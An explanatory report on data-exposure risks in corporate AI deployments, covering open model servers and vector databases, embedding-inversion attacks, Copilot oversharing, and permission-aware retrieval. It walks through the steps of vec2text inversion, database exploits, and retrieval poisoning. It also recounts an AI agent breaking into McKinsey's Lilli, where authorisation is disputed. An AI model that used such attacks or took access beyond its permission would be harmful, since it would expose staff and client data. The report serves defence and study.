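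Other products in the scan did much better. Only 24 of more than 12,000 installations of Open WebUI, a chat interface for local models, lacked a login. Marr found that many AI projects have logins turned off when first installed, so an organisation's choice of software may matter as much as how careful its engineers are.

The totals differ because the studies counted different things. SentinelLABS added up every host it saw in almost ten months, and could have counted a home computer more than once if its internet address changed. Intruder looked only at servers with suggestive names and counted those that replied. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows how much the method matters. Censys found Ollama on 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. Removing likely honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers) left 10,600, and about 1,500 of those answered a prompt. Rapid7's scan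 of 10 November 2026 found 7,675 open servers. A figure in the thousands is a more realistic estimate than 175,000 of how many servers a stranger could use on a given day.

Censys found that the number of internet-facing systems running 44 AI products rose from about 164,000 in October 2025 to nearly 268,000 in July 2026, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Censys did not establish how many of them an attacker could exploit.

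An open server may not contain any company data. In the SentinelLABS study, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and many may hold only a model that anyone can download. But Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the open servers it studied, and suspects that many of these support searches of internal documents. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier investigation by the security firm Legit Security, which found emails, financial records and keys on open model servers and vector databases.

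Attackers find these servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests were only checks of what was there, such as asking for a list of models. Another 7.5% were searches for secrets such as cloud credentials, and 5.8% were attempts to use the model without permission.

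Attackers often target open model servers for free computing power. Sysdig, a cloud security firm, analysed a case in which an attacker used an open Ollama server to run a hacking tool. The Hacker News has also reported on a criminal service that finds open model servers and sells access to them. The owner may get a large electricity bill but lose no data. However, Rapid7 found signs of more intrusive visits. More than half of the open servers in its scan showed signs of access by strangers, and on 55 of them the model names contained paths to password files and other sensitive files. Rapid7 could not tell from the scan whether anyone had read those files.

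### What a model server holds in memory

Marr saw no immediate risk of data exposure from the open Ollama servers themselves, because Ollama does not store messages. However, this only partly protects them. In May 2026, the security firm Cyera disclosed a flaw (CVE-2026-7482) that let an attacker copy part of the server's working memory, which can contain conversations that were never saved to disk.

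Ollama can create a new model from an uploaded file. The file includes a figure for how much data it contains, which versions before 0.17.1 did not check properly. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the file into memory that held other data, and copied that data into the new model. An attacker could then use Ollama's normal publishing function to send the model to their own server, and none of these steps required a login.

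According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the memory could contain API keys, the developer's standing instructions and other users' conversations. An in-house server has to work on readable text, just as a provider's does, and it often serves many people at once. A manager's question about a dismissal and a lawyer's draft contract could be in memory together, even if neither person is allowed to open the other's files. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) adds that developers often connect coding agents to Ollama, so the source code and files that the agent reads also pass through the server. A stolen API key could give the attacker access to other systems.

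Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed to the internet, far more than the one-day scans found. Cyera sells data security products, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. It also wrote that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. The NVD entry and SentinelLABS both state that by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, although NVD notes that many people change the setting. The flaw was still serious, with a score of 9.1 out of 10 from Cyera and 8.8 in the NVD entry.

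Anyone who could reach the server over the office network could have used the flaw, including a curious employee or an intruder who had taken over a single laptop. Even a firm with no public servers needed the update. Cyera also recommends putting a login in front of the server, keeping it on a separate part of the network and restricting its outgoing connections. Restricting outgoing connections would make it much harder for an attacker to send stolen memory to an outside machine, but it would not stop the image leak, because that request comes from the employee's own computer.

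The table compares a provider's service with a model on the organisation's own machines. A private cloud falls in between.

| Exposure | Effect of moving in-house | What to watch for afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff read prompts | Removes it | The organisation's own administrators may be able to read them |
| Provider keeps chats, by choice or by court order | Removes it | A court can still demand the organisation's own logs |
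| Intruder breaks into the provider | Removes it | The in-house server becomes a target |
| Data leaves the permitted region | Usually removes it | Foreign branches, and cloud models offered by local software |
| Staff paste data into public apps | Leaves it | A weak in-house model may drive staff back to public apps |
| The system creates extra copies of data | Leaves it | The copies are now the organisation's to protect and delete |
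| Assistant shows staff files they should not see | Leaves it | Permissions on the files and the assistant's own account |
| Planted text makes the assistant leak data | Leaves it | A smaller model may be easier to fool |
| Agent changes records or misuses credentials | Leaves it | How much access the agent has |
| Fine-tuned model reproduces training records | Leaves it | Who can query the model or copy its weights |
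| Model server accepts strangers without a login | Adds it | Default settings and changes to the network |
| Model software has an unpatched flaw | Adds it | The organisation has to find and install updates |
| Downloaded model file contains malicious code | Adds it | Where the file came from |

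## What new copies of the data does an AI system make?

An AI office assistant can leave the text of one document in half a dozen new places, whoever owns the machines. In the purchasing example, the text of the supplier's contract is already in the search index, and each question about it can leave more copies in logs and caches. If the firm later deletes the contract or restricts it to the legal team, those copies stay as they are unless somebody has built software that applies the same change to them.

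| Derived copy | What it holds | Who can usually read it | If the firm deletes or restricts the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage chunks | The document's own words in pieces, often with its name and location | Database administrators and the assistant's service account | No change until the index updates, or longer if updates skip deletions or permissions |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers for each chunk | The same people | Same as for chunks |
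| Chat histories | Questions and answers, with anything quoted from the document | The user, administrators and sometimes the provider | No change; chats follow their own retention rules |
| Debugging traces | Search results, tool requests and often the whole context window | Developers, and any outside company that hosts the tracing tool | No change until the trace expires |
| Caches | Partly processed prompts, or finished answers kept for reuse | Server administrators, and sometimes later users | No change until the entry expires or somebody clears it |
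| Uploaded files | A full copy of the file | The user, administrators and often the provider | No change; the upload is a separate file |

Developers need the text that the model received to find out why an assistant gave a bad answer, so they keep it in debugging traces. An engineer reading a trace can therefore see passages from a contract that only the purchasing department is allowed to open.

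An answer cache stores finished answers and returns one when a later question looks similar enough. If the cache doesn't check users' identities, somebody in marketing could receive an answer that the assistant wrote for a buyer, without the assistant searching the documents again. Uploading a long file can also create more than one copy, because many assistants index the file as well as storing it.

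Chunks and embeddings are the easiest copies to delete, since an index can record which document each one came from. Chat answers have no equally reliable record of their sources. A firm deleting a supplier's contract could search its chat logs for the supplier's name, but it would miss an answer that gave the contract's terms without naming the supplier. A short retention period is more reliable because it removes old chats without anyone having to trace their sources.

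A firm can also strip sensitive details from documents before indexing them, which protects every copy made from the index. But an assistant can't find a patient's record by name if the names are gone. *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), suggests that in such cases the protection may have to come after retrieval, which leaves the details in the database. It also found that few of the papers specify which form of leakage they protect against. A buyer of a "private RAG" product may want to ask which of the copies it covers.

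### Do embeddings hide their text?

People cannot read an embedding, and some organisations treat it as a safe substitute for the text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that keeps only embeddings to comply with a policy of storing as little data as possible. Somebody may still be able to recover the text from those embeddings.

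Recovering text from an embedding is called inversion. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It assumes that the attacker has stolen some embeddings and can send text to the encoder, the model that produced them. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends a large collection of public text to the encoder and trains two models on the results. Elaasar and Lopes used a collection of about 8.8 million short web passages.

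2. The first model turns a stolen embedding into a rough guess at the text.

3. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets its embedding.

4. Software compares the two embeddings. The difference between them indicates how the guess is wrong.

5. The second model, the corrector, uses that difference to rewrite the guess. The attacker then repeats the last three steps until the match stops improving.

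The corrector C produces the next guess as x_(t+1) = C(e, φ(x_t), e − φ(x_t), x_t), where φ is the encoder, e is the stolen embedding and x_t is the current guess. Suppose the original text was "The supplier must give 60 days' notice." A first guess might be "The supplier has to give notice", which would have a similar embedding, and a later round might add the 60 days.

Earlier methods tried to recover the text in one step. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes vec2text's improvement on them to its repeated correction, which takes longer to run. *ctELM* (2026), a paper on embeddings of clinical trials, notes that vec2text can recover short texts accurately if it runs for enough rounds. In the best result that Morris and colleagues reported, it exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or roughly 25 words.

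In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes tested the method on two commercial encoders and an older open one. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five rounds of correction. The table shows, for two of the categories, how many texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

| Encoder | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
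|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are lower than the 92% from 2023, but the texts and settings differed, so the drop does not show that newer encoders are safer. The failed attempts were often close. On a 100-point measure of similarity to the original, average scores for ordinary prose were above 87 with every encoder. That measure does not show whether the attack recovered names or amounts of money, which could matter more to a firm than the exact wording.

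The health-related text had a high recovery rate, but it consisted of requests to a chatbot, not patient records. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made these requests easy to guess. Short pieces of program code were the hardest to recover.

All these results are for short texts. A passage in a RAG index is often a paragraph or more, but its embedding contains no more numbers than a single sentence's, so exact recovery should be harder. Equipment is not much of an obstacle, though, since training the attack on OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards.

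Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method in which the attacker trains a text generator on public data using their own encoder. The attacker then needs only a small number of leaked embeddings to work out a linear transformation, in effect a table of multipliers, that converts the victim's embeddings into a form the generator can use. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no advance training. A general language model proposes sentences, and software scores them against the stolen embedding while gradually learning how the two encoders correspond.

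Both methods still send queries to the victim's encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, every reconstruction attack it compared needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts paired with their embeddings. A firm that trains a private encoder and keeps outsiders away from it therefore has some protection, but a firm that uses a commercial encoder has almost none, because anyone can buy access to the same one. Firms may also name their supplier publicly. McKinsey's technology chief told The Stack, a trade site, in early 2025 that the firm's assistant used OpenAI's embedding models.

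Another defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing or sharing it. *TextCrafter* (2025) proposes a way of choosing the noise, and acknowledges that stronger noise makes reconstruction harder but can also make the embeddings less useful. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first trains a model to remove the noise, then trains the inverter and corrector on the cleaned embeddings. A defence that works against ordinary vec2text may therefore do worse against an attacker who expects it.

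In most systems, the vector database stores the passages alongside their embeddings, so an intruder could read the text without reconstructing it from the embeddings (inversion). Inversion matters mainly when embeddings are sent or kept without their text, for instance when a firm sends only the embeddings to an outside search service.

### Vector databases open to the internet

Chroma, a popular open-source vector database, stores each passage as plain text and does not require a login unless the administrator turns that on. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) tried to read 1,170 Chroma databases that it could reach over the internet. About a third (406) returned some data without a login. The rest returned an error or were empty.

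Most of the 406 databases seemed to be experiments with little data of any value, so the survey does not show hundreds of corporate leaks. But some were clearly in use. Several held details of flats and hotels in and around India, which a customer could have learned from the chatbot anyway. The most notable one leaked personal information about people in Canva's creator programme. Another held customer support chats that a company had apparently loaded to improve its chatbot's answers. The chatbot might repeat those customers' messages to other customers, and anyone who found the database could read them directly.

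An open database can also let a stranger change what the assistant reads. UpGuard demonstrated this on a test system by deleting correct passages and adding ones that sent users to an attacker's site. The model would treat the planted text like any other search result.

UpGuard compares Chroma, which has logins off by default, with Elasticsearch, an older search database. Elasticsearch's developers also left logins off at first because they thought the application in front of the database should handle security, but they changed the default after frequent leaks.

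### The Chroma flaw that a login did not stop

In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-45829, in Chroma's Python server. *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) explains that anyone creating a new collection of documents can choose its embedding model. The server downloaded that model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, before checking the user's login. A model's files can include code, so an attacker could name their own model and the server would run its code before rejecting the request. That code could read everything the server process could, including the stored documents and any keys to other systems.

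HiddenLayer first contacted Chroma in February and tried three more times before publishing. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher said they had told Chroma about the flaw in November 2025 and had also received no reply.

The flaw was still present in version 1.5.8 when HiddenLayer published, and the next release did not fix it. In mid-July PyPI Stats, a site that tracks Python packages, listed 1.5.9 as the latest version and flagged it for the same flaw. OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, a public catalogue of flaws in open-source software, shows no available fix in its entries for the Python package, the later dated 29 June. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), published on 10 September, covers a related flaw that lets a logged-in user with permission to update collections run code in much the same way. It lists 1.5.9 as the last affected version and does not list a fixed version.

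Seventy-three percent of the Chroma servers that HiddenLayer found on the internet ran version 1.0.0 or later, the versions with the May flaw. The share that an attacker could take over was probably lower, because Chroma also offers a server written in Rust, which does not have this flaw. Tonglet recommends switching to the Rust server, or else letting only trusted machines connect to the Python server.

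Switching would still leave a firm exposed to a separate flaw in the Rust server, which HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reported in June. Any logged-in user who has a collection's ID can read, change or delete its contents, even if the collection belongs to another tenant, such as a different customer or department. A firm that kept its personnel files and staff handbook in separate sections of one server could not rely on that separation. The Python server has the same problem, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), last updated on 28 October, lists it as affected up to version 1.5.9. Until fixed versions are available, a firm whose groups must not see each other's data would be safer running a separate server for each group, closed to everyone else.

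### McKinsey's assistant, February 2026

McKinsey launched its in-house assistant, Lilli, in 2023 so that staff could analyse documents and ask questions about the firm's research. On 28 February 2026 an AI agent run by CodeWall, a security start-up, broke into Lilli's database. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the attack, which used an ordinary database flaw. The agent started with no login and found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which other programs use Lilli. Twenty-two of these endpoints required no login.

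One of those endpoints saved users' searches to the database. Lilli's database queries had the usual placeholders for users' values, but the software put the field names from each request directly into the database command, so anyone who changed a field name could change the command. Error messages from the database revealed how the command was built, and after 15 attempts the agent began to receive real data. CodeWall says it had full read and write access to the database within two hours.

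The agent reported that it could reach:

- 46.5 million chat messages in plain text
- 3.68 million document chunks, with the storage locations of the original files
- 57,000 user accounts
- 95 sets of system prompts (the assistant's standing instructions) and model settings

The agent also found signs of copies outside McKinsey's own database, including more than 266,000 document indexes at OpenAI.

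The total of 46.5 million messages suggests that McKinsey deleted few old chats. CodeWall says that staff sent Lilli more than 500,000 prompts a month. At that rate, with one answer to each prompt, the total would take almost four years to accumulate, which is longer than Lilli had existed. The software may have created some of the messages itself, but the total is still hard to reconcile with a short retention period. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses a data exposure in another AI system, where logging every interaction made a simple configuration mistake more harmful.

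McKinsey confirmed the flaw and fixed it within hours of learning about it. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised third party had accessed client data or confidential client information. This does not contradict CodeWall's figures, because McKinsey's statement is about access to client data and does not address how many staff messages the agent could reach. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up*, points out that CodeWall mixes up what its agent could reach, what it read and what it took away.

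Kiledjian, a security analyst, considers the flaw credible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals. The totals might be row counts from the database rather than records the agent opened. CodeWall also has a commercial interest in the story because it sells automated security testing.

The two sides disagree most directly about files. CodeWall lists "728,000 files" but then says the file names alone were sensitive and mentions direct download links. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes a list of 728,000 file names and quotes a person close to McKinsey saying the files were stored separately and "never at risk". The evidence supports calling them file names, because CodeWall has not shown that its agent opened any files or that the links worked.

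Keeping files in separate storage does not protect text that an assistant has already copied out of them. If CodeWall's account is right, the 3.68 million chunks contained the knowledge base that Lilli searched, and an intruder could have read them without opening the original files. A file name in a list can also reveal a confidential project.

Whether McKinsey authorised the test is less clear than some reports suggest. McKinsey has a public policy on reporting security flaws, hosted by HackerOne. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that "in our view" following this policy counted as explicit authorisation. He also said McKinsey's staff checked the blog post and agreed when to publish it. According to DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours* (2026), the test was part of the HackerOne programme, which covers systems McKinsey designates.

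Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli was one of those systems, and argues that a disclosure policy does not give blanket permission to explore a live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the access as unauthorised. McKinsey's phrase "this researcher or any other unauthorized third party" could mean the same. McKinsey evidently cooperated once it knew about the flaw, but there is no public evidence that it approved the test beforehand.

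The same database held the system prompts, and the flaw let an attacker change data as well as read it. Later reports often mention "95 writable system prompts", but CodeWall's figure of 95 also includes model settings. Nobody has reported that any of them were changed. An attacker who changed the prompts could have altered Lilli's answers for every user, for example by telling it to drop its safety rules or to include confidential details in documents that consultants might send to clients.

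CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian thinks this is too sweeping, because some firms record database changes and keep earlier versions of their settings. He recommends both for system prompts, along with monitoring for unexpected edits. Storing the prompts where the public-facing software could only read them would have prevented this attack from altering them, but it would still have exposed the chats and chunks.

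## Why do assistants show employees files they were never meant to see?

The intruder in the McKinsey case got in through a software flaw, but an employee can read confidential files even when all the software works correctly. This happens through oversharing, where somebody gives files wider permissions than their owner intended. The permission check only looks at whether the access control list gives the employee access, so it cannot detect that the list is wrong.

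Microsoft limits Copilot to data that the employee has permission to view, but the organisation may have given that permission unintentionally. In its deployment guidance, Microsoft calls oversharing "one of the most common risks" for organisations introducing Copilot. In *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, an employee asks about the company's structure and the answer includes confidential details of a coming reorganisation.

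### How permissions become too wide

Suppose a personnel manager sets up a SharePoint site for a staff survey and opens it to the whole company. Two years later a colleague saves a redundancy plan there because the site is convenient. Everyone in the company can now open the plan, although nobody decided to publish it.

Microsoft's post lists five common causes. Sites may be open to the whole company, and sharing links may be set to "everyone" by default. A built-in group called "everyone except external users" lets people share with all staff in one step. A folder's permissions can stop matching those of the site around it, and labels that would trigger stricter rules may be missing. Microsoft's own settings contribute, since SharePoint starts with what Microsoft describes as "the most permissive option" for sharing. People also keep old group memberships when they change jobs, and Microsoft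 warns that sites without active owners often become overshared.

Wide permissions did less harm when people had to search by hand. An employee using SharePoint's search box had to suspect that a redundancy plan existed, think of the right words and open the results. An assistant searches by meaning and reads the files itself, so an employee can come across the plan without looking for it.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a comic sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

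Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it. He argues that the designers of permission systems relied on the effort involved to deter curious people, but agents don't get tired. The argument is sound, but "many cases" is vague, and Bargury has a commercial interest in the problem, since Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026 to police AI agents inside companies.

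### How much company content is overshared?

The best measurements come from companies that scan their customers' systems. Varonis' *47% of Organizations Had at Least 1,000 Sensitive Files* (2017) used 80 risk assessments that the data security vendor carried out for customers and potential customers in 2016, years before Copilot existed. About 48 million of the 236.5 million folders, or one in five, were open to groups that covered a whole organisation. In 47% of the organisations, every employee could open at least 1,000 sensitive files.

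Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) covers 1,000 organisations. In 90% of them, all employees could reach some sensitive files through Copilot, and the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all staff. The 90% figure is about double the 2016 percentage, but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier one counted only organisations with at least 1,000 exposed files.

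Concentric AI, another vendor, analysed a set of its customers in the first half of 2025 and found that each had, on average, more than two million sensitive records shared without restrictions (*Data Risk Report*, 2025). A Concentric AI report cited in Stone's *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (2025) put the overshared portion of business-critical data at 16%, or an average of 802,000 files per organisation.

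Both vendors decide what counts as sensitive and sell products that address the problem, and organisations that ask for a scan may already suspect trouble, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the vendors examined real systems instead of asking managers for their impressions, and the problem would be small only if their figures were very wrong.

The scans show what employees could open, but the evidence of what assistants have shown them comes mostly from surveys. In April 2026, *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported the answers of more than 850 IT and security leaders in Europe and North America. ShareGate sells software for managing Microsoft 365. While 93% of respondents were confident in how they governed Microsoft 365, only 51% had completed an organisation-wide review after turning on its AI tools. The 29% figure could be too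 low, since an employee who learns a colleague's salary from Copilot has little reason to tell the IT department. It could also overstate oversharing, because "AI-driven data exposure" may include other kinds of leak.

Concern about oversharing has delayed some Copilot projects. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports a survey, published in July, in which 66% of 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers had delayed or cancelled a deployment over fears that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. Most respondents (86%) were in the United States. CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint, and its 66% figure counts a short delay the same as a cancellation.

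Another figure from the survey, 73%, has been reported in two ways. CoreView says 73% are concerned that AI is already revealing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, says that 73% of the organisations that delayed deployment did so for this reason. CoreView's own wording is safer to use. Neither version is evidence that a leak took place.

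### Microsoft's clean-up blueprint

Microsoft's blueprint for reducing oversharing has three phases, the first of them optional. Stout (2025), in *Foundational oversharing protection for Microsoft 365 E3 customers*, gives the steps and durations for organisations on one of Microsoft's standard business licences:

1. **Pilot (two to four days).** Administrators list the 100 most visited sites, run reports on permissions and sensitive content, and choose up to 100 low-risk sites for a small group of Copilot users. They turn off the "everyone except external users" group and test data protection rules without enforcing them.

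2. **Deploy (two to four weeks).** Administrators look for overshared sites and ask the owners to review who has access. They restrict critical sites to chosen groups, mark sites as private, create sensitivity labels and begin enforcing the rules.

3. **Operate (a month or more).** Administrators automate the reports, find owners for abandoned sites, restrict or delete inactive ones, and remove content that the organisation no longer needs.

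The second phase looks optimistic for a large firm. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations postponed access reviews or limited them because they took too long, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. A report can show within minutes that a site is open to 5,000 people, but someone who knows the content still has to decide whether it should be.

Stout also suggests Restricted SharePoint Search as an optional control for the pilot. It limits Copilot's searches to approved sites. But according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), new customers have been unable to turn it on since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working on 31 January 2027. Microsoft instead recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides selected sites from Copilot and company-wide search.

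Replacing an approved list with a list of hidden sites means that a forgotten site is searchable until somebody notices the risk, rather than hidden until somebody reviews it. Microsoft will not transfer the old settings automatically, and warns that restricted content may become discoverable if administrators do nothing. The replacement may also require another licence, as Berry (2026) notes in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, though Microsoft includes it with paid Copilot licences.

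Hiding a site makes its files harder to find again, which is useful during a review, but it does not correct the site's permissions. An employee who has a link to the redundancy plan can still open it. Restricted Access Control blocks anyone outside a chosen group, even if they have an old link.

### Labels and data loss prevention

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or an automatic rule attaches to a file or email. The label can encrypt the content and limit what each reader may do with it. Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that enforces rules about sensitive data, for example by stopping Copilot from using anything with a certain label. Labels and DLP add a second layer of protection when permissions are too wide. They also help when an employee needs to read a document that the firm does not want an AI system to process.

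The encryption settings treat viewing text and copying it as separate rights. According to Microsoft, Copilot will not summarise an encrypted document that the user may view but not copy from, though it can still provide a link. DLP rules work on labelled content whether or not it is encrypted, but Microsoft says the item can still appear among the answer's citations. If Brenda's employer had labelled the restructuring file, Copilot would have withheld its contents, but she could still have learned a lot from the file name.

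The table shows what each control would do for a redundancy plan saved on a site that all staff can open.

| Control | Can Copilot use the text when it searches? | Who can still open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Usually only if the site is on the approved list | All staff |
| Restricted Content Discovery | No | All staff |
| Restricted Access Control | Only for members of the chosen group | Members of the chosen group |
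| DLP rule for the file's label | No, but it may cite the file | All staff |
| Encryption that allows viewing but not copying | No, but it may link to the file | People with viewing rights |

Labels protect only the files that have them, and Varonis found labelled files at one in ten of the companies it examined. Labelling a whole site does not label the files inside it. The DLP rules for labelled content also do not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files stored outside SharePoint and OneDrive. DLP does not scan the contents of files that users upload with a prompt.

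Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, expected in January 2027, that would keep some unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork. It would exclude them only if software had already classified them as sensitive.

In group chats, an assistant can expose files even when permissions are set correctly. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a shared Teams channel but checks only the permissions of the person asking, so it can summarise a file for colleagues who are not allowed to open it. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules for labelled files cannot prevent this. Microsoft warns the person asking about the risk, and administrators can turn the agent off.

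### The February 2026 labelling error

In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft's software stopped part of this second layer from working. Some firms had set DLP rules to keep emails labelled as confidential out of Copilot Chat, but the assistant still summarised those in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first raised the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory dated 3 February. The protection was fairly new, since Microsoft (2025) had scheduled its general release for August 2025.

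The users saw summaries of emails they had written themselves. Microsoft told Windows Report, for *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, that the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. It also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is harder to accept, because the customers' rules were still in place but the software did not apply them. A law firm that had promised a client it would keep AI away from certain correspondence could have broken that promise without anyone new reading the emails. A summary would also have left another copy of the information in the chat history.

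Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, and later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. The Office365ITPros writer then sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. The reply mentioned an internal reference but left out its contents, as the rule required. The fix had already reached the writer's organisation, so the test shows the repaired behaviour and not the error. TechInformed found nothing in the public incident records about when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

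### Who should fix oversharing?

CoreView's chief executive, Simon Azzopardi, said of oversharing that "the risk was always there" and that AI had made it visible. The Varonis figures from 2016 support the first claim. But the harm from an open file depends on how many people read it, as well as how many could. A redundancy plan that two people stumble across in five years does less damage than one an assistant quotes to anyone who asks about next year's budget. Turning on the assistant therefore increases the risk even if no permissions change, so the people who make that decision share responsibility for the clean-up.

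Site owners usually know best who should read their files, but some have left and others may not realise how widely their site is open. Administrators can see the permissions but often can't tell which are mistakes. Microsoft lets administrators give site owners the power to hide their own sites, and calls this "shared responsibility". That makes sense for day-to-day decisions, as long as someone senior provides staff time for the reviews and can postpone the launch if the reviews are not finished.

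Office365ITPros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends restricting access early in a deployment while administrators gather evidence about which sites to make available. This makes the assistant less useful at first, but employees can ask for documents they cannot find, and administrators cannot undo a disclosure such as an employee learning that she is losing her job. Before opening more sites, administrators could also sign in with an ordinary employee's permissions and ask the assistant about salaries, redundancies and disciplinary cases.

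Microsoft is responsible for some of the work. Customers could not repair the February error themselves, and Microsoft chooses SharePoint's default sharing settings. A stricter default would mean fewer new open sites to clean up, though it would not close the ones that are already open.

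## How can document search for a model enforce permissions?

Correcting the permissions on a firm's files only helps if the assistant's search applies them. Microsoft builds this into Copilot, but a firm with its own assistant has to add it.

Suppose the buyer from the earlier example asks why a supplier has raised its prices. Of the ten passages that best match the question, three come from purchasing files and seven from the legal team's file on a dispute with the supplier, which the buyer is not allowed to read. The table compares five ways to run this search.

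| Design | Passages the model receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared index, read by a service account | 10, including 7 restricted | Very little |
| Filtering after the search | 3 | Extra searching to replace what the filter removes |
| Filtering before the search | 10 permitted | Updating the permissions stored with every passage |
| Rules inside the database | 10 permitted | Slower searches in some cases |
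| Live check against the source system | 3, unless the search covers only an approved list | Extra requests for every question |

### One shared index

In the simplest design, a service account searches every document without checking who is asking. The model can then put details of the legal dispute into the buyer's answer. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports that shared retrieval without permission checks leaked data between tenants in 98–100% of probes. This design is suitable only if everyone who can use the assistant may read every document in the index, as with a staff handbook.

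### Filtering after the search

The easiest check to add is a filter that removes forbidden passages from the search results before they reach the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this as the weakest of three methods and insufficient on its own. The database has already returned the forbidden text, so if the filter fails, nothing else stops that text from reaching the model.

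In the example, the filter leaves three passages, which may not be enough for a good answer. If the screen also shows that there were ten matches, the buyer learns that restricted files about the supplier exist. The software can fetch more candidates. To end up with ten passages, it needs about 33 candidates if the buyer is allowed to read three in ten, and about 1,000 if the buyer is allowed to read one in a hundred. These figures assume that permitted passages are spread evenly through the results.

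*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a result from Namboothiri in which filtering documents after retrieval still exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. This figure probably counts restricted passages that reached the retrieval software, not restricted facts that reached users, since a working filter removes the passages before the model answers. The exposure still matters if a re-sorting model or a debugging trace receives the passages before they are filtered.

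### Filtering before the search

A firm can instead store permission details with each passage and search only the passages the user may read. The buyer then gets ten permitted passages, and the number of results gives no hint of the legal file. Seven of the ten ranked lower than the passages they replaced, so they may be less useful.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested permission filtering before the vector search on 1,000 invented company documents belonging to four tenants. It leaked nothing across 500 queries.

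Filtering first can make a search less thorough. Large vector databases save time by following links between similar passages instead of comparing the question with every passage. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) notes, citing Chronis and colleagues, that permission filters break the assumptions behind this shortcut. If most of the linked passages are off limits, the search may miss permitted ones it would normally find.

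A firm can give each group its own section of the index, called a namespace, instead of filtering by permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as strong protection for the most sensitive material. However, if several groups need the same document, the firm has to copy it into each group's section or create a section for each combination of groups. Ten groups have 1,023 possible combinations, though most firms would need only a few of them.

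A permission filter on the first search also does not cover later steps that fetch more text. Thornton added a knowledge graph, which records the people, suppliers and systems that each passage mentions. The software started from passages the user was allowed to read and followed shared names to other passages without checking permissions again. This put restricted material into the context window for 334 of 350 ordinary queries (95%), without any attacker. The rate was about 70% on 50,000 Enron emails and 8.5% on company filings, where tenants had fewer names in common.

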